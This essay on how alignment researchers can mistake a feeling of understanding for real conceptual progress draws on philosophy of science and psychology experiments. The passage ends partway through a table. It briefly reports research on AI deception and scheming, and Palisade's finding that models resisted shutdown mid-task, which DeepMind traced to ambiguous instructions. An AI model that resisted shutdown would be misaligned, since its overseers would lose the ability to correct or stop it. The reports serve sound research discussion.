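# Mistaking the feeling of understanding for real conceptual progress in AI alignment

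## What deconfusion research is and how one can be wrong about having succeeded

Deconfusion is research that aims to let people think about a topic without repeatedly and unknowingly talking nonsense. The term comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. There it means trying to make concepts such as agency, goal-directedness or corrigibility (roughly, not resisting correction or shutdown) clear enough to reason with. It is a large part of conceptual alignment research, which deals with the ideas and definitions people use to think about alignment rather than experiments on AI systems. The first sign of success is usually a feeling that a concept has become clearer, but researchers sometimes have that feeling when it has not.

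In a typical disappointment, a researcher struggles with an argument for weeks until it suddenly seems to make sense, along with many related ideas. Then a colleague finds a weak step, or the two discover that they mean different things by a central term, so that the conclusion is trivially true on one meaning and trivially false on the other. The researcher now knows that this line of reasoning fails, but often cannot explain why in a way that would help anyone else. They also cannot show that the conclusion is false, since nobody has settled what the terms should mean. People with mathematical training may decide that they should have started from equations, but that approach has its own pitfalls.

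The standard description of deconfusion comes from Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The entry *Deconfusion* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research appears, quotes it and adds that people now use the word for any domain. Soares's example is infinity. A ten-year-old wonders how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 had the same trouble. By the age of twenty Soares did not, because mathematicians after 1700, Georg Cantor above all, had worked out concepts that a student can simply learn. On Cantor's account, two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members. Adding eight members to an infinite list leaves it the same size,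 because one can pair the new list with the original by shifting everything along by eight places. Subtracting infinity has no single answer, so a student who has learned these concepts can see that the question about subtraction relied on an invalid step.

### Why alignment researchers wanted it

Soares recalls conversations about AI risk in 1998 that went in circles, with serious people saying that the economy was already superintelligent or that one could just unplug the machine. Those conversations improved as the concepts did, but Soares thought that the remaining concepts, including "optimization" and "aiming", were still too imprecise for the job. These concepts matter because training might produce an AI system whose internal targets differ from the ones its developers trained it towards, just as evolution selected genomes for reproduction and produced humans who want ice cream and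 use birth control. To say whether a technique prevents this, one has to say what it means for a system to have an internal target, which Soares admitted he could not do without risking nonsense.

Another of Soares's examples, harder to dismiss than the first, is a program that plays Go. It reasons about a Go board, and intuitively it will not take over the world however much computing power it gets. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to arise only in systems that reason about the real world, but it is unclear what that kind of reasoning is. Early humans did it without knowing that equations describe the universe. Why should a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits count as a representation of reality when a chessboard does not? Until someone can answer that, nobody can say exactly which systems these difficulties apply to.

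People often call AI alignment pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, explains the term in its note *Pre-paradigmatic* as the lack of a generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods. The lack matters because a science's concepts determine what there is to explain, what counts as evidence and how to measure progress, as Nguyen (2026) argues about intelligence in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*.

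The gap has not closed since 2018. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find three meanings of "alignment" in the literature: that a system reliably does the task its developers intend, that its use does not worsen undesirable social trends, and that a future, very capable system does not pursue its own goals against human interests. The same work can count as progress under one meaning and a setback under another. For example, training a model to make things up less often improves its reliability but also makes it more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not want without further safeguards.

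Lower-level concepts are in a similar state. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on deception, scheming and other human-sounding failures of AI systems, and finds that researchers often define the same term differently. Two benchmarks for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) share little beyond the name. One consists entirely of tasks in a Linux computer system, and the other consists mostly of questions. Standards of measurement vary too. When Gupta and colleagues changed only how an automated judge scored the same model outputs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

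In a settled field, a researcher who misreads a concept soon finds that their reading conflicts with the shared definition. Without a shared definition, a researcher can make a difficult concept seem clear by adopting, without noticing, a meaning that avoids the difficulty, and find nothing in the literature that contradicts it. Still, agreement on a single definition would be the wrong test of success. Nguyen points to a collection of some seventy definitions of intelligence and doubts that a universal one is possible; the gain from conceptual work is that people can see more precisely what they disagree about.

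### Understanding and the sense of understanding

Besides the feeling, the researcher needs understanding itself, which the philosopher of science Petri Ylikoski distinguishes from the sense of understanding in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009). On his view, understanding is the ability to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different, based on knowledge of what depends on what. The sense of understanding is the feeling of having grasped something. The two often occur together, which is why people confuse them, but either can occur without the other.

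Ylikoski gives three ways in which people show that they understand something.

People who understand something know what will happen if they change it and what they cannot make it do. The more ways they can control it, the better they understand it. For example, a mechanic who can repair more kinds of failure understands the engine better.

When people cannot intervene, as with the past or distant objects, they can make predictions. The measure is then how many different circumstances the predictions cover and how precise they are.

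They can also explain, which for Ylikoski means answering questions about why something happened and what would have happened if things had been different. The more questions they can answer, and the more varied those questions are, the better they understand. In science, people need this third ability even if they have the other two, because they have to make their knowledge explicit.

Requiring researchers to explain their ideas clearly can be hard on people who are right. Soares mentions Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell put it into a few equations. Faraday could show with experiments that his understanding was real. A deconfusion researcher who cannot yet explain an idea may also understand something real, but usually has no experiment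 to show it.

All three measures refer to range, which makes them useful against self-deception. A concept nearly always fits the cases its author had in mind while shaping it, so the test is whether it "transfers", meaning that it also works for new cases or for people who did not help develop it. Soares relied on the second kind of transfer when he said that deconfusion can pass from one person to another, as it did from Cantor to generations of students. The ability itself has to pass, so a phrase that spreads without making its new users better at predicting or explaining anything has not transferred.

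A person who feels they understand something but lacks the matching ability has what may be called false clarity. Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, treats the feeling of understanding as a signal to stop looking for more information. The signal is useful even if it sometimes misfires, since understanding anything completely would take forever. But the feeling is all or nothing ("now I got it!"), while understanding comes in degrees and can cover some aspects of a thing and not others. Psychologists have found that people overestimate their ability to explain how things work, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Ylikoski suspects that scientists do the same, since they have no expert's answer to compare with their own and don't know in advance what a finished explanation would look like. This is a hypothesis, as Ylikoski had little direct research on scientists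 to draw on. If it holds for established sciences, it should hold more strongly in fields where people still disagree about what the question is.

### An example: having a goal

Suppose a researcher who has been puzzling over what it means for an AI system to have a goal decides that a system is goal-directed if it acts to maximize the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each way things could go. The definition is exact, connects the problem to a large body of economics and decision theory, and seems to distinguish a chess program from a rock. The researcher no longer feels confused.

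The word "some" is the problem, because any behavior maximizes expected utility for a suitable utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that does nothing but twitch. For any fixed rule of behavior, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which the system follows the rule at each step, and 0 to every other history. Any system that follows its rule, including the rock, is then certain to get 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximizes expected utility.

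The definition gives the researcher none of the three abilities. They can't use it to predict whether a new system that meets it will resist being switched off, since resisting and not resisting both maximize some utility function. They can't use it to change the training so that the system becomes less goal-directed, because whatever the changed training produces will also meet the definition. Nor can they use it to explain why the system turned left. They can say that its utility function ranked turning left higher, but they know that only because the system turned left, so the explanation is circular.

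Expected utility can still be a useful idea. If the researcher commits in advance to a particular utility function, such as one that depends only on a bank balance at the end of the day, much behavior no longer fits it and the researcher can start making predictions. The AI Impacts essay goes on to argue that considerations of consistency do push AI systems towards goal-directed behavior. But that argument needs further premises, and the researcher felt the clarity before adding any of them.

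### Why the mistake is costly here

Researchers in every field have ideas that seem clear but turn out to be empty, and how soon they find out depends on the field. A mathematician who thinks a proof is complete can write it down and have a reader or a proof-checking program verify it line by line.

Experiments can also show that an interpretation is wrong. Palisade Research reported that AI models sometimes resisted being shut down in the middle of a task, and a natural reading was that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a brief investigation of the same setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team read the model's reasoning and found a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the prompt to make clear that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. This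 is evidence against the self-preservation reading in this setup, but it doesn't show how models behave in other settings.

Often, neither experiments nor formal methods can check whether a concept has been clarified correctly. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates research that can be checked in these ways from conceptual research, where one thinks, argues, comes to a view, "and … that's it". He counts formalizing alignment concepts as conceptual research, along with philosophy and futurism, and rates the human record of judging such work as fairly weak because disagreements about it are widespread and persistent. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, outsiders had to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few demonstrations of what the new understanding let anyone do, and that it was very hard to know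 what ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later. Soares also remarked that a successful result of this kind tends to sound obviously true once somebody states it, but a restatement of what everyone already knew sounds obviously true as well.

A field does not reliably correct a false sense of understanding over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without evidence, that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use this case to show how a science recovers from poor judgment by testing and revising, but they doubt that alignment can rely on the same process. Researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves,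 so they study stand-ins and then have to judge what the results show. In the paper's view, most of the field's research at any given moment could be right or most of it could be wrong, and we might be unable to tell which. A mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

This is perhaps too bleak a description of all conceptual work. Carlsmith notes that older, purely theoretical discussions of deceptive AI systems have become partly testable as the systems improved, so sometimes the test is only delayed. But the delay can be very long for people who depend on the result. Soares expected some deconfusions to become possible only after others had matured, which means that an empty early concept can waste years of honest work that builds on it. By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and outreach. We can't infer from that change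 whether its concepts were sound, since a group may leave a line of research because time is short.

Researchers and reviewers therefore have to use other checks as a partial substitute for the proofs and experiments available elsewhere. They can write out the supposed mechanism step by step, restate the idea without its special vocabulary, compare an elegant framing or formal definition with the thing it was meant to capture, and ask how much evidence their colleagues' agreement provides. They can also use AI models to look for objections and apply the idea to cases it was not built for, which comes closest to testing transfer directly.

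## How much evidence the feeling of understanding provides

When a concept suddenly seems clear, a researcher learns something about their own state of mind, but not necessarily much about the concept. If the feeling is worthless as evidence, they should ignore it and go straight to the checks. If it is usually right, ignoring it wastes information and may discourage people from following good ideas they cannot yet defend. Philosophers of science have defended positions close to both, and psychologists have measured how often sudden insights are correct.

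### Trout's case against the feeling, and the replies

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding gives no reason to think an explanation is good. Part of his argument is historical. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared accepting a good explanation to turning a key in a lock, and Trout answers that alchemists surely felt the key turn too. He also cites the physician Galen, who explained melancholy by black bile, and Ptolemy, who thought it idle to ask why heavy objects move towards the center of the universe because he found it obvious that the earth was there. Trout admits that correct theories can be just as satisfying, as natural selection was to Darwin. But if false theories produce the feeling as readily as true ones, nobody can use it to tell them apart.

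Trout also uses two psychological biases to explain why false theories feel right. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have predicted it. Before President Nixon went to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely they thought various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months afterward, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias. Anyone constructing an explanation is in a similar position, because they already know what they have to explain.

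Trout suggests demonstrating this over lunch by telling a colleague that John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are more likely to help someone in need when more bystanders are present. The colleague will probably say that this is obvious and explain why, and can then be told that the real finding was the opposite. Similarly, once a researcher has adopted a definition of agency, it can seem inevitable, but a rival definition might have seemed just as inevitable if they had come across it first.

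The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that their answers were correct. At odds of 100 to 1, people should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

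Ylikoski agrees with Trout that the feeling is unreliable but thinks studies of overconfidence are the wrong evidence for this. They test knowledge of facts, such as which disease kills more people, and Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations. Psychologists also disagree about whether people are overconfident in general, partly because experimenters can make people look overconfident by choosing questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Ylikoski prefers to rely on the illusion of explanatory depth, a narrower effect that does not depend on that general bias.

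The objection is fair, but it may not reassure alignment researchers much, because the questions that deconfusion deals with are a bit like an experimenter's trick questions. For example, people work on what it means for a system to have a goal because the obvious answers turned out not to work. Even if people are well calibrated on ordinary questions, they may be overconfident on questions like this one.

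In *The Value of Understanding*, Grimm (2011) takes a middle position. He sides with Trout against the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it. Grimm answers that people often can't tell by reflection how the world works. Someone might find that the refrigerator has stopped, see that it is unplugged, and feel that they understand why it stopped. But the refrigerator may have short-circuited before somebody unplugged it for fear of fire. To the person who finds it, the mistaken explanation seems just as good as the correct one would.

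Grimm nevertheless thinks that Trout concludes too much from a list of famous failures. Ptolemy was wrong about the heavens, but he was presumably right, many times a day, about why a fire would not catch or why a horse was limping. Experiments also suggest that people are good at working out what depends on what. Alison Gopnik and colleagues showed children a machine that lit up and played music when certain objects were placed on it, and children as young as two worked out which objects had this power. Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked adults to work out which of three imaginary aliens was reading the others' minds. The adults did well by watching, and much better when they could change an alien's thoughts and see what followed.

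The children and adults had no false beliefs about the subject to begin with, whereas Ptolemy's false beliefs made the correct explanation seem absurd. Grimm therefore calls the feeling conditionally reliable. According to de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, the main condition is accurate background beliefs, because people tend to feel that they understand something when it fits their other beliefs. The philosopher Peter Lipton goes further and suggests that the feeling can guide scientists towards the "loveliest" explanation, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true.

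Grimm's condition is difficult to meet in deconfusion research. An alignment researcher may have accurate background beliefs about probability or computation, and can give some weight to a feeling of understanding on those subjects. But the researcher judges a new account of goal-directedness partly by existing ideas about goals, beliefs and choices, which come mostly from dealing with people and are the ideas in doubt. An account can feel right because it fits those ideas, even if they are wrong.

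Henk de Regt and Trout disagree about what understanding is, but neither would accept an explanation because it felt right. In *Discussion note* (2004), de Regt defends understanding against Trout's charge that it is irrelevant to knowledge, but does not defend the feeling. De Regt writes that "the phenomenology of understanding has no epistemic function", as de Regt and colleagues report. De Regt's view in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* is based on skill instead. Scientists need intelligible theories to explain things, on this view, and a theory is intelligible to them if they have the skills to use it fruitfully. Trout answered that de Regt had missed his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding.

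De Regt's account has the advantage that other people can observe a skill. A colleague can watch whether a researcher can use a new concept to build a model of some system, without asking how clear the concept seems. But as Ylikoski points out, being able to use a theory is different from understanding what it is about, and people can become very good at using false theories. Someone could learn to describe any program in terms of an empty theory of agency, quickly and without mistakes.

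### Clarity as a reason to stop thinking

Like Ylikoski, C. Thi Nguyen treats the feeling of understanding as a signal to stop looking. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen warns that a person may therefore stop before finding the flaw that would have removed the feeling. Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, supported by several observations by psychologists, sociologists and historians that it would explain.

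Nguyen examines how real understanding feels to explain how a system of thought could produce clarity without understanding. When people understand something, facts they could not place before suddenly fit. Afterwards they can sort new cases easily, explain them quickly and tell others how things connect. A system can produce all of these experiences by offering a few connected categories that are easy to apply and a ready explanation for whatever happens. It need not survive a thorough investigation if people feel satisfied before they begin one.

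Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's clearest case. Someone who believes that a hidden group controls the press can explain almost any news report, and any criticism of the theory, as the group's work. Each objection that the believer easily explains adds to the feeling of clarity. Nguyen quotes a flat-earth filmmaker who said that the universe had become "more manageable".

A system can create a misleading feeling of understanding without anyone intending it to. A university where Nguyen once worked required departments to enter test scores in a database, which automatically counted them as support for the department's learning outcomes, then for the university's, and finally for its "Core Values". Using the system gave Nguyen a sense of grasping connections, because the database did link each multiple-choice test to values such as "Community". But these connections were only between database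 entries, and someone could master them without learning how well the students were being taught.

An alignment researcher could build such a system of thought by accident. For example, they might divide the parts of any AI system into "steering" parts, which determine what it pursues, and "supporting" parts, which help it get there. They class a planner as steering and a memory as supporting. When the contents of the memory change what the system pursues, they explain that the memory was steering on that occasion, and the framework seems to have handled a difficult case. After twenty such cases, they can apply it to any system within seconds and teach it to a colleague in ten minutes. Each case has made the framework feel clearer, but none could have counted against it, because the researcher has never been able to say in advance which parts would steer.

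Nguyen recommends becoming suspicious of ideas that are effortless and seem to explain everything. This is a bad rule for rejecting ideas, since good ones also make difficult questions easy. A student who has learned Cantor's way of comparing infinite collections can solve the puzzle about adding eight to infinity in a minute. But using the rule to decide which ideas to check takes little effort. The student can say what Cantor's account rules out, such as pairing off the whole numbers with all the points on a line, while the framework of steering and supporting parts doesn't rule out anything.

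Nguyen also distinguishes long-term inquiry from everyday decisions, which helps to settle how far to follow Trout's advice to ignore the feeling. The advice may suit science and philosophy, where many people work on a question over generations and can wait for better evidence. It suits everyday decisions less well, because people have to act before the evidence is in. A deconfusion researcher makes both kinds of decision. They don't need to accept a new account of corrigibility this week, but they do need to decide whether to spend next month on it. Ylikoski observes that scientists mostly choose which theory to work on rather than which to believe. It seems reasonable to let the feeling influence the choice of what to work on, but to give it much less weight in deciding whether an account is correct.

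### Ease is not the same as truth

Some of the feeling of clarity comes from fluency, the ease with which a person processes a statement or idea. Psychologists have found that familiarity alone makes people more likely to accept an idea, and that a more legible font makes them more likely to believe a statement. Ease can be a sign of accuracy, because people often find a subject easy after a lot of experience with it, and experience tends to make them accurate. But a clearer font makes a statement easier to read without adding any evidence for it.

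Nguyen describes an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach (2010), who concluded that fluency is a good guide to truth when most of the statements a person encounters are true, and a better one the larger that majority is. Suppose, for example, that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process, and that someone has often heard a hundred statements about cooking, of which eighty are true. A statement about cooking that comes easily to them then has an 80% chance of being true. If only twenty of the hundred are true, a statement that comes just as easily has a 20% chance of being true, and the person can't tell the two situations apart from the feeling alone.

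People can change how much they rely on fluency only if they find out that it has misled them. Nguyen contrasts bridge-building, where a bad theory leads to bridges that fall down, with morality and aesthetics, where no obvious failure reveals bad reasoning. Conceptual work on alignment is closer to morality and aesthetics in this respect.

The statements about goal-directedness that a researcher has read most often may well be the ones in their own drafts. After a month of rereading and rephrasing a definition, they will find it very easy to process, whether or not it is any good. So an idea that seems clearer after a month of work may only have become more familiar.

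### What experiments on insight have found

The best evidence that the feeling of understanding is a sign of being right comes from puzzles. *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions* (Salvi et al., 2016) reports four experiments. In one, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had to find a fourth that goes with each ("apple"). In another, they had to recognize an object in a scrambled picture. They had about fifteen seconds for each puzzle, and after answering they said whether the solution had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out step by step. On the word puzzles, 94% of the sudden solutions were correct, compared with 78% of those worked out step by step. On the visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 63%.

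This difference is real, and it is evidence against the view that the feeling has no connection with being right. The odds of being correct were about four times as high for sudden solutions as for analytic ones on the word puzzles (roughly 16 to 1 compared with 3.5 to 1) and about twice as high on the visual ones.

Part of the difference may come from the time limit. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a sudden solution arrives complete or not at all, whereas someone working step by step can run out of time and guess. Answers in the last five seconds were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 10% for earlier answers, and most of the late wrong answers came from people working analytically. Researchers who work on the concept of agency have no such deadline. They also lack the puzzle solvers' quick way to check an answer. Once "apple" comes to mind, it takes a second to try "crabapple", "pineapple"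 and "applesauce", so the feeling may come partly from having already checked the answer.

Magic tricks are perhaps a closer comparison, because a viewer can think of a plausible method that the magician didn't use. In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) showed 70 people 37 tricks and asked them how each was done. People rated how strongly they had felt an "aha" with each solution and how certain they were of it. Correct solutions came with stronger "aha" experiences and more certainty on average, but people also had "aha" experiences with wrong solutions, which psychologists call false insights.

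People can also attach the feeling to the wrong idea. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people statements in which one word was an anagram, and asked them to try to unscramble the word and then rate how true the statement was. People gave higher ratings to statements whose anagrams they had solved, including false ones. The effect was especially large, about 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an "aha" experience. Their insight into the anagram was genuine, but it had no bearing on whether the statement was true.

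The same mistake is easy to make in research. A researcher trying to define corrigibility may spend an afternoon on whether two conditions in the definition are equivalent, and suddenly see how to prove that they are. The proof may well be correct. If they then write a paragraph about what it means for corrigible systems, that paragraph may seem convincing too, even though the proof doesn't support it. It would help to write down at the time exactly which claim became clear, before adding anything else.

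### Working out how much the feeling should count

The experiments suggest that the feeling is evidence, but how far it should move someone depends on how likely the idea was to be right beforehand (its prior probability). To see how much this matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that the feeling accompanies 90% of a researcher's right ideas and 30% of their wrong ones.

If half of a researcher's 1,000 ideas are right, 450 of the 500 right ideas come with the feeling of understanding, and so do 150 of the 500 wrong ones. Of the 600 ideas that feel right, 450 are right, or 75%. If only 5% of the ideas are right, 45 of the 50 right ideas come with the feeling, and so do 285 of the 950 wrong ones. Of the 330 ideas that feel right, only 45 are right, or about 14%. The feeling is equally good at separating right ideas from wrong ones in both cases, since it comes with 90% of the right ideas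 and 30% of the wrong ones. Most of the ideas that feel right in the second case are wrong because there were so many more wrong ideas to begin with.

| Share of ideas that are right | Chance that an idea is right if it comes with the feeling | Chance that it is right if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 13% |
| 20% | 43% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% | Under 1% |

The last column shows that in this example the lack of the feeling is stronger evidence than its presence. An idea that still seems confused is very unlikely to be right. This assumes that right ideas nearly always come with the feeling, which Trout would dispute. People learn a great deal without being aware of it. For example, they recognize words faster in voices they have heard before, even though they never tried to learn the voices. Faraday's contemporaries might also have been wrong to dismiss ideas that he could not yet make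 clear to them. If the feeling accompanied only 60% of right ideas, an idea without it would still have a 36% chance of being right in the first row of the table.

The 90% and 30% are assumptions, but their ratio of three is similar to what the puzzle experiments found, where sudden solutions had two to four times the odds of being correct that analytic ones had. The ratio could easily be lower in conceptual research. A researcher who has worked on a problem for months and badly wants to be done with it might have the feeling with 60% of their wrong ideas. Starting from 5%, the feeling would then raise the chance of being right to only about 7%.

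The calculation also shows roughly how good the other checks have to be. In the 5% case, the feeling leaves 45 right ideas and 285 wrong ones. To raise the chance of being right to one half, a further check would have to be more than six times as likely to pass a right idea as a wrong one, and reasonably independent of the feeling. Asking oneself the next morning whether the idea still seems clear would not be independent enough, because whatever caused the feeling the first time is probably still there.

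### Which prior fits a field without settled concepts

Nobody has measured how often new accounts of alignment concepts are right, and it is not obvious how to do so, but there is an argument that the rate is low. Suppose ten researchers have each proposed an account of what it is for a system to have a goal. Each account seemed clear to its author, but they all contradict one another. At most one can be right, so their average chance of being right is at most 10%, even though every author had the feeling of understanding. If that feeling triples the odds that an account is right, the average chance before counting the feeling as evidence was under 4%.

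This calculation simplifies real disagreements. Some of the ten accounts may answer different questions and so not conflict, just as people who mean different things by "alignment" do not always contradict each other. Some may also be partly right. Still, where competent people have held incompatible views for years, 5% seems a better starting estimate than 50% for the probability that a claim to have finally clarified a concept is correct.

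Researchers will usually find this too pessimistic in their own case, but they have reason to distrust that reaction. Ylikoski mentions experiments in which people judged an event much more probable once they had a story that explained it. Someone who has spent weeks working out an account has been treating it as true to see where it leads, and may have become more confident in it as a result. If they then estimate the prior from how plausible the account seems, they count the same feeling twice. A better way to estimate it would be to look at earlier accounts of the same concept that also seemed clear to their authors and count how many held up.

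Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning and reasoning, saw people arrive at a convenient prior when he asked three junior alignment researchers to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* by writing a complete plan before making a move. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. When the plan failed, they found another doubtful assumption and again gave it about 70%, though one eventually went down to 60%. All nine predictions were wrong. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One solved the level on the first try, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. The samples are very small, and the game is designed to mislead players, but the same reasoning is easy to recognize in research, where "this has to be true or the problem is hopeless" can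 turn into "this is probably true".

Arnold had a similar experience with a problem from *Thinking Physics*, a book of physics puzzles. He tried several approaches, looked for considerations he had missed, and made models and estimates. The work felt productive and reasonable, but his answer was wrong. He found this out because the puzzle had a known solution. His study partner got it right by a different method that relied more on thought experiments. The case shows that even careful work can feel like progress when it is leading to a wrong answer, so a researcher cannot rule out false clarity by remembering how hard they tried. A single case cannot show how often this happens.

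The prior also depends on what the researcher claims. "This definition does not count a rock as having goals" is a narrow claim, and a careful person with the right training may be right about such claims more than half the time. The feeling of having seen why the claim holds is then some evidence that it does, and the researcher can check it by going through the definition. "This definition captures what matters about having goals" is much broader and has a much lower prior. A researcher can move from the first claim to the second without noticing, and keep a level of confidence that was reasonable for the first but is far too high for the second.

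## Writing out the mechanism step by step

A researcher who suspects that an idea only seems clear can check by trying to write down how it works. They rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, write out the whole chain of causes, answer a few questions that require knowledge of the mechanism, and then rate their understanding again. They can do this alone, and afterward they can look for gaps in what they wrote.

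### The original experiments

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used this procedure in 2002 to demonstrate the illusion of explanatory depth. The blogger Willenbring mentions that their participants included Yale graduate students, so a good education does not seem to protect people from the illusion.

According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, connecting each step causally to the next, then answered a diagnostic question about each one, and then read a short explanation by an expert. After each of these three tasks, they rated again how well they had understood the thing at the start. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive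 Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated the experiment with a manual air pump, and their diagnostic question asked how pulling the handle made air enter the chamber.

The psychologist Steven Sloman told Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*, that people began by placing themselves around the middle of the scale. Their ratings then dropped sharply each time they rated themselves again, and Ylikoski reports that their own ignorance often shocked them. In a later experiment, Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, asked 99 people about either everyday devices or mental disorders, and the average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.03 after they wrote explanations.

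People overrate their understanding of mechanisms more than they overrate other kinds of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil also tested people on facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta), and the plots of films. The illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and plots, perhaps because someone who tries to name the capital of Brazil finds out at once whether they can. So a researcher who accurately judges which papers they have read, or which theorems they can prove, may still misjudge how well they understand a mechanism.

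Rozenblit and Keil suggest four causes, and each has a counterpart in work on alignment concepts.

People may confuse what they remember with what they can work out from the object in front of them. Someone looking at a bicycle can see how the chain drives the wheel, and may not notice how much of their explanation comes from looking. A researcher with a draft definition open on the screen can make the same mistake, and should close the draft before writing out the mechanism.

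People may also mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how it works. Someone who knows that the brakes stop a car can feel that they understand the brake lines and pads too. Similarly, "the oversight process catches bad plans" describes what a part of an AI system is for, but not how it would work.

People also find it hard to test their own understanding of how something works, because they have little idea what a complete explanation would look like. They rarely write such explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from. Alignment researchers write a lot, but writing an essay about why a concept matters gives them no practice in explaining a mechanism.

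### Why a list of reasons is not enough

Thinking hard about a subject does not by itself expose the illusion. In a second experiment, Zeveney and Marsh asked 100 people to rate their understanding of eight mental disorders, including depression and schizophrenia. Half of them then tried to explain each disorder, while the other half listed as many of its characteristics as they could. The average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who explained, but barely changed among those who listed characteristics, going from 2.97 to 3.02.

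Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) found the same contrast in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, which asked people about complex policies. People who explained in detail how a policy would work then rated their understanding lower than before, but people who gave reasons for their position did not. The study also reported that explaining made people's political attitudes more moderate. However, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) found no increase in moderation in three close, preregistered replications. The check does not depend on this effect, because a researcher can discover what they can't explain without changing their opinions.

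Much of what researchers naturally write about a new concept is closer to a list than an explanation. They might give five reasons why a definition of agency is attractive, name the systems it covers and describe the confusions it avoids. All of this can be true, but writing it down may leave them just as confident as before, because they never have to say how one thing leads to another.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people in the original experiments had overrated themselves partly because they misunderstood the question. Someone rating their understanding of zippers may think of what a zipper does, which they know well, and only later discover that the experimenters want to know how the teeth lock together. So the researchers told some of their 83 students to rate only how well they understood how each device physically worked. This made the later drop in ratings smaller by about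 0.6 standard deviations, and for the air pump the illusion disappeared. Comparing a device with similar ones did not help students explain it better, as the researchers had hoped it would. The explanations stayed shallow, and the drop in ratings grew.

This is a fair criticism of the original experiments, since part of the drop comes from comparing answers to two different questions. But the same ambiguity can mislead a researcher with no experimenter to point it out. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* observes, someone who is pairing a phone with a speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. A researcher can know exactly what corrigibility is for and mistake this for knowing what would make a system corrigible. They should therefore rate their understanding of the mechanism from the beginning, and their confidence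 may fall before they start writing.

### What a lower rating means

Experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) suggest that the drop is a poor measure of how far the researcher had overrated this particular idea. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one of them and then rated all six again. Their average rating fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device they had explained, and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the devices they had not.

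A second experiment added a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. This group's ratings also fell, but only about half as much. The table compares these results with those of Zeveney and Marsh.

| What people did between the two ratings | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the device they were rating (Meyers and colleagues) | 3.47 | 3.11 |
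| Explained a different device (Meyers and colleagues) | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| Copied an unrelated description (Meyers and colleagues) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Explained the mental disorder they were rating (Zeveney and Marsh) | 2.98 | 2.31 |
| Listed characteristics of the disorder (Zeveney and Marsh) | 2.97 | 3.02 |

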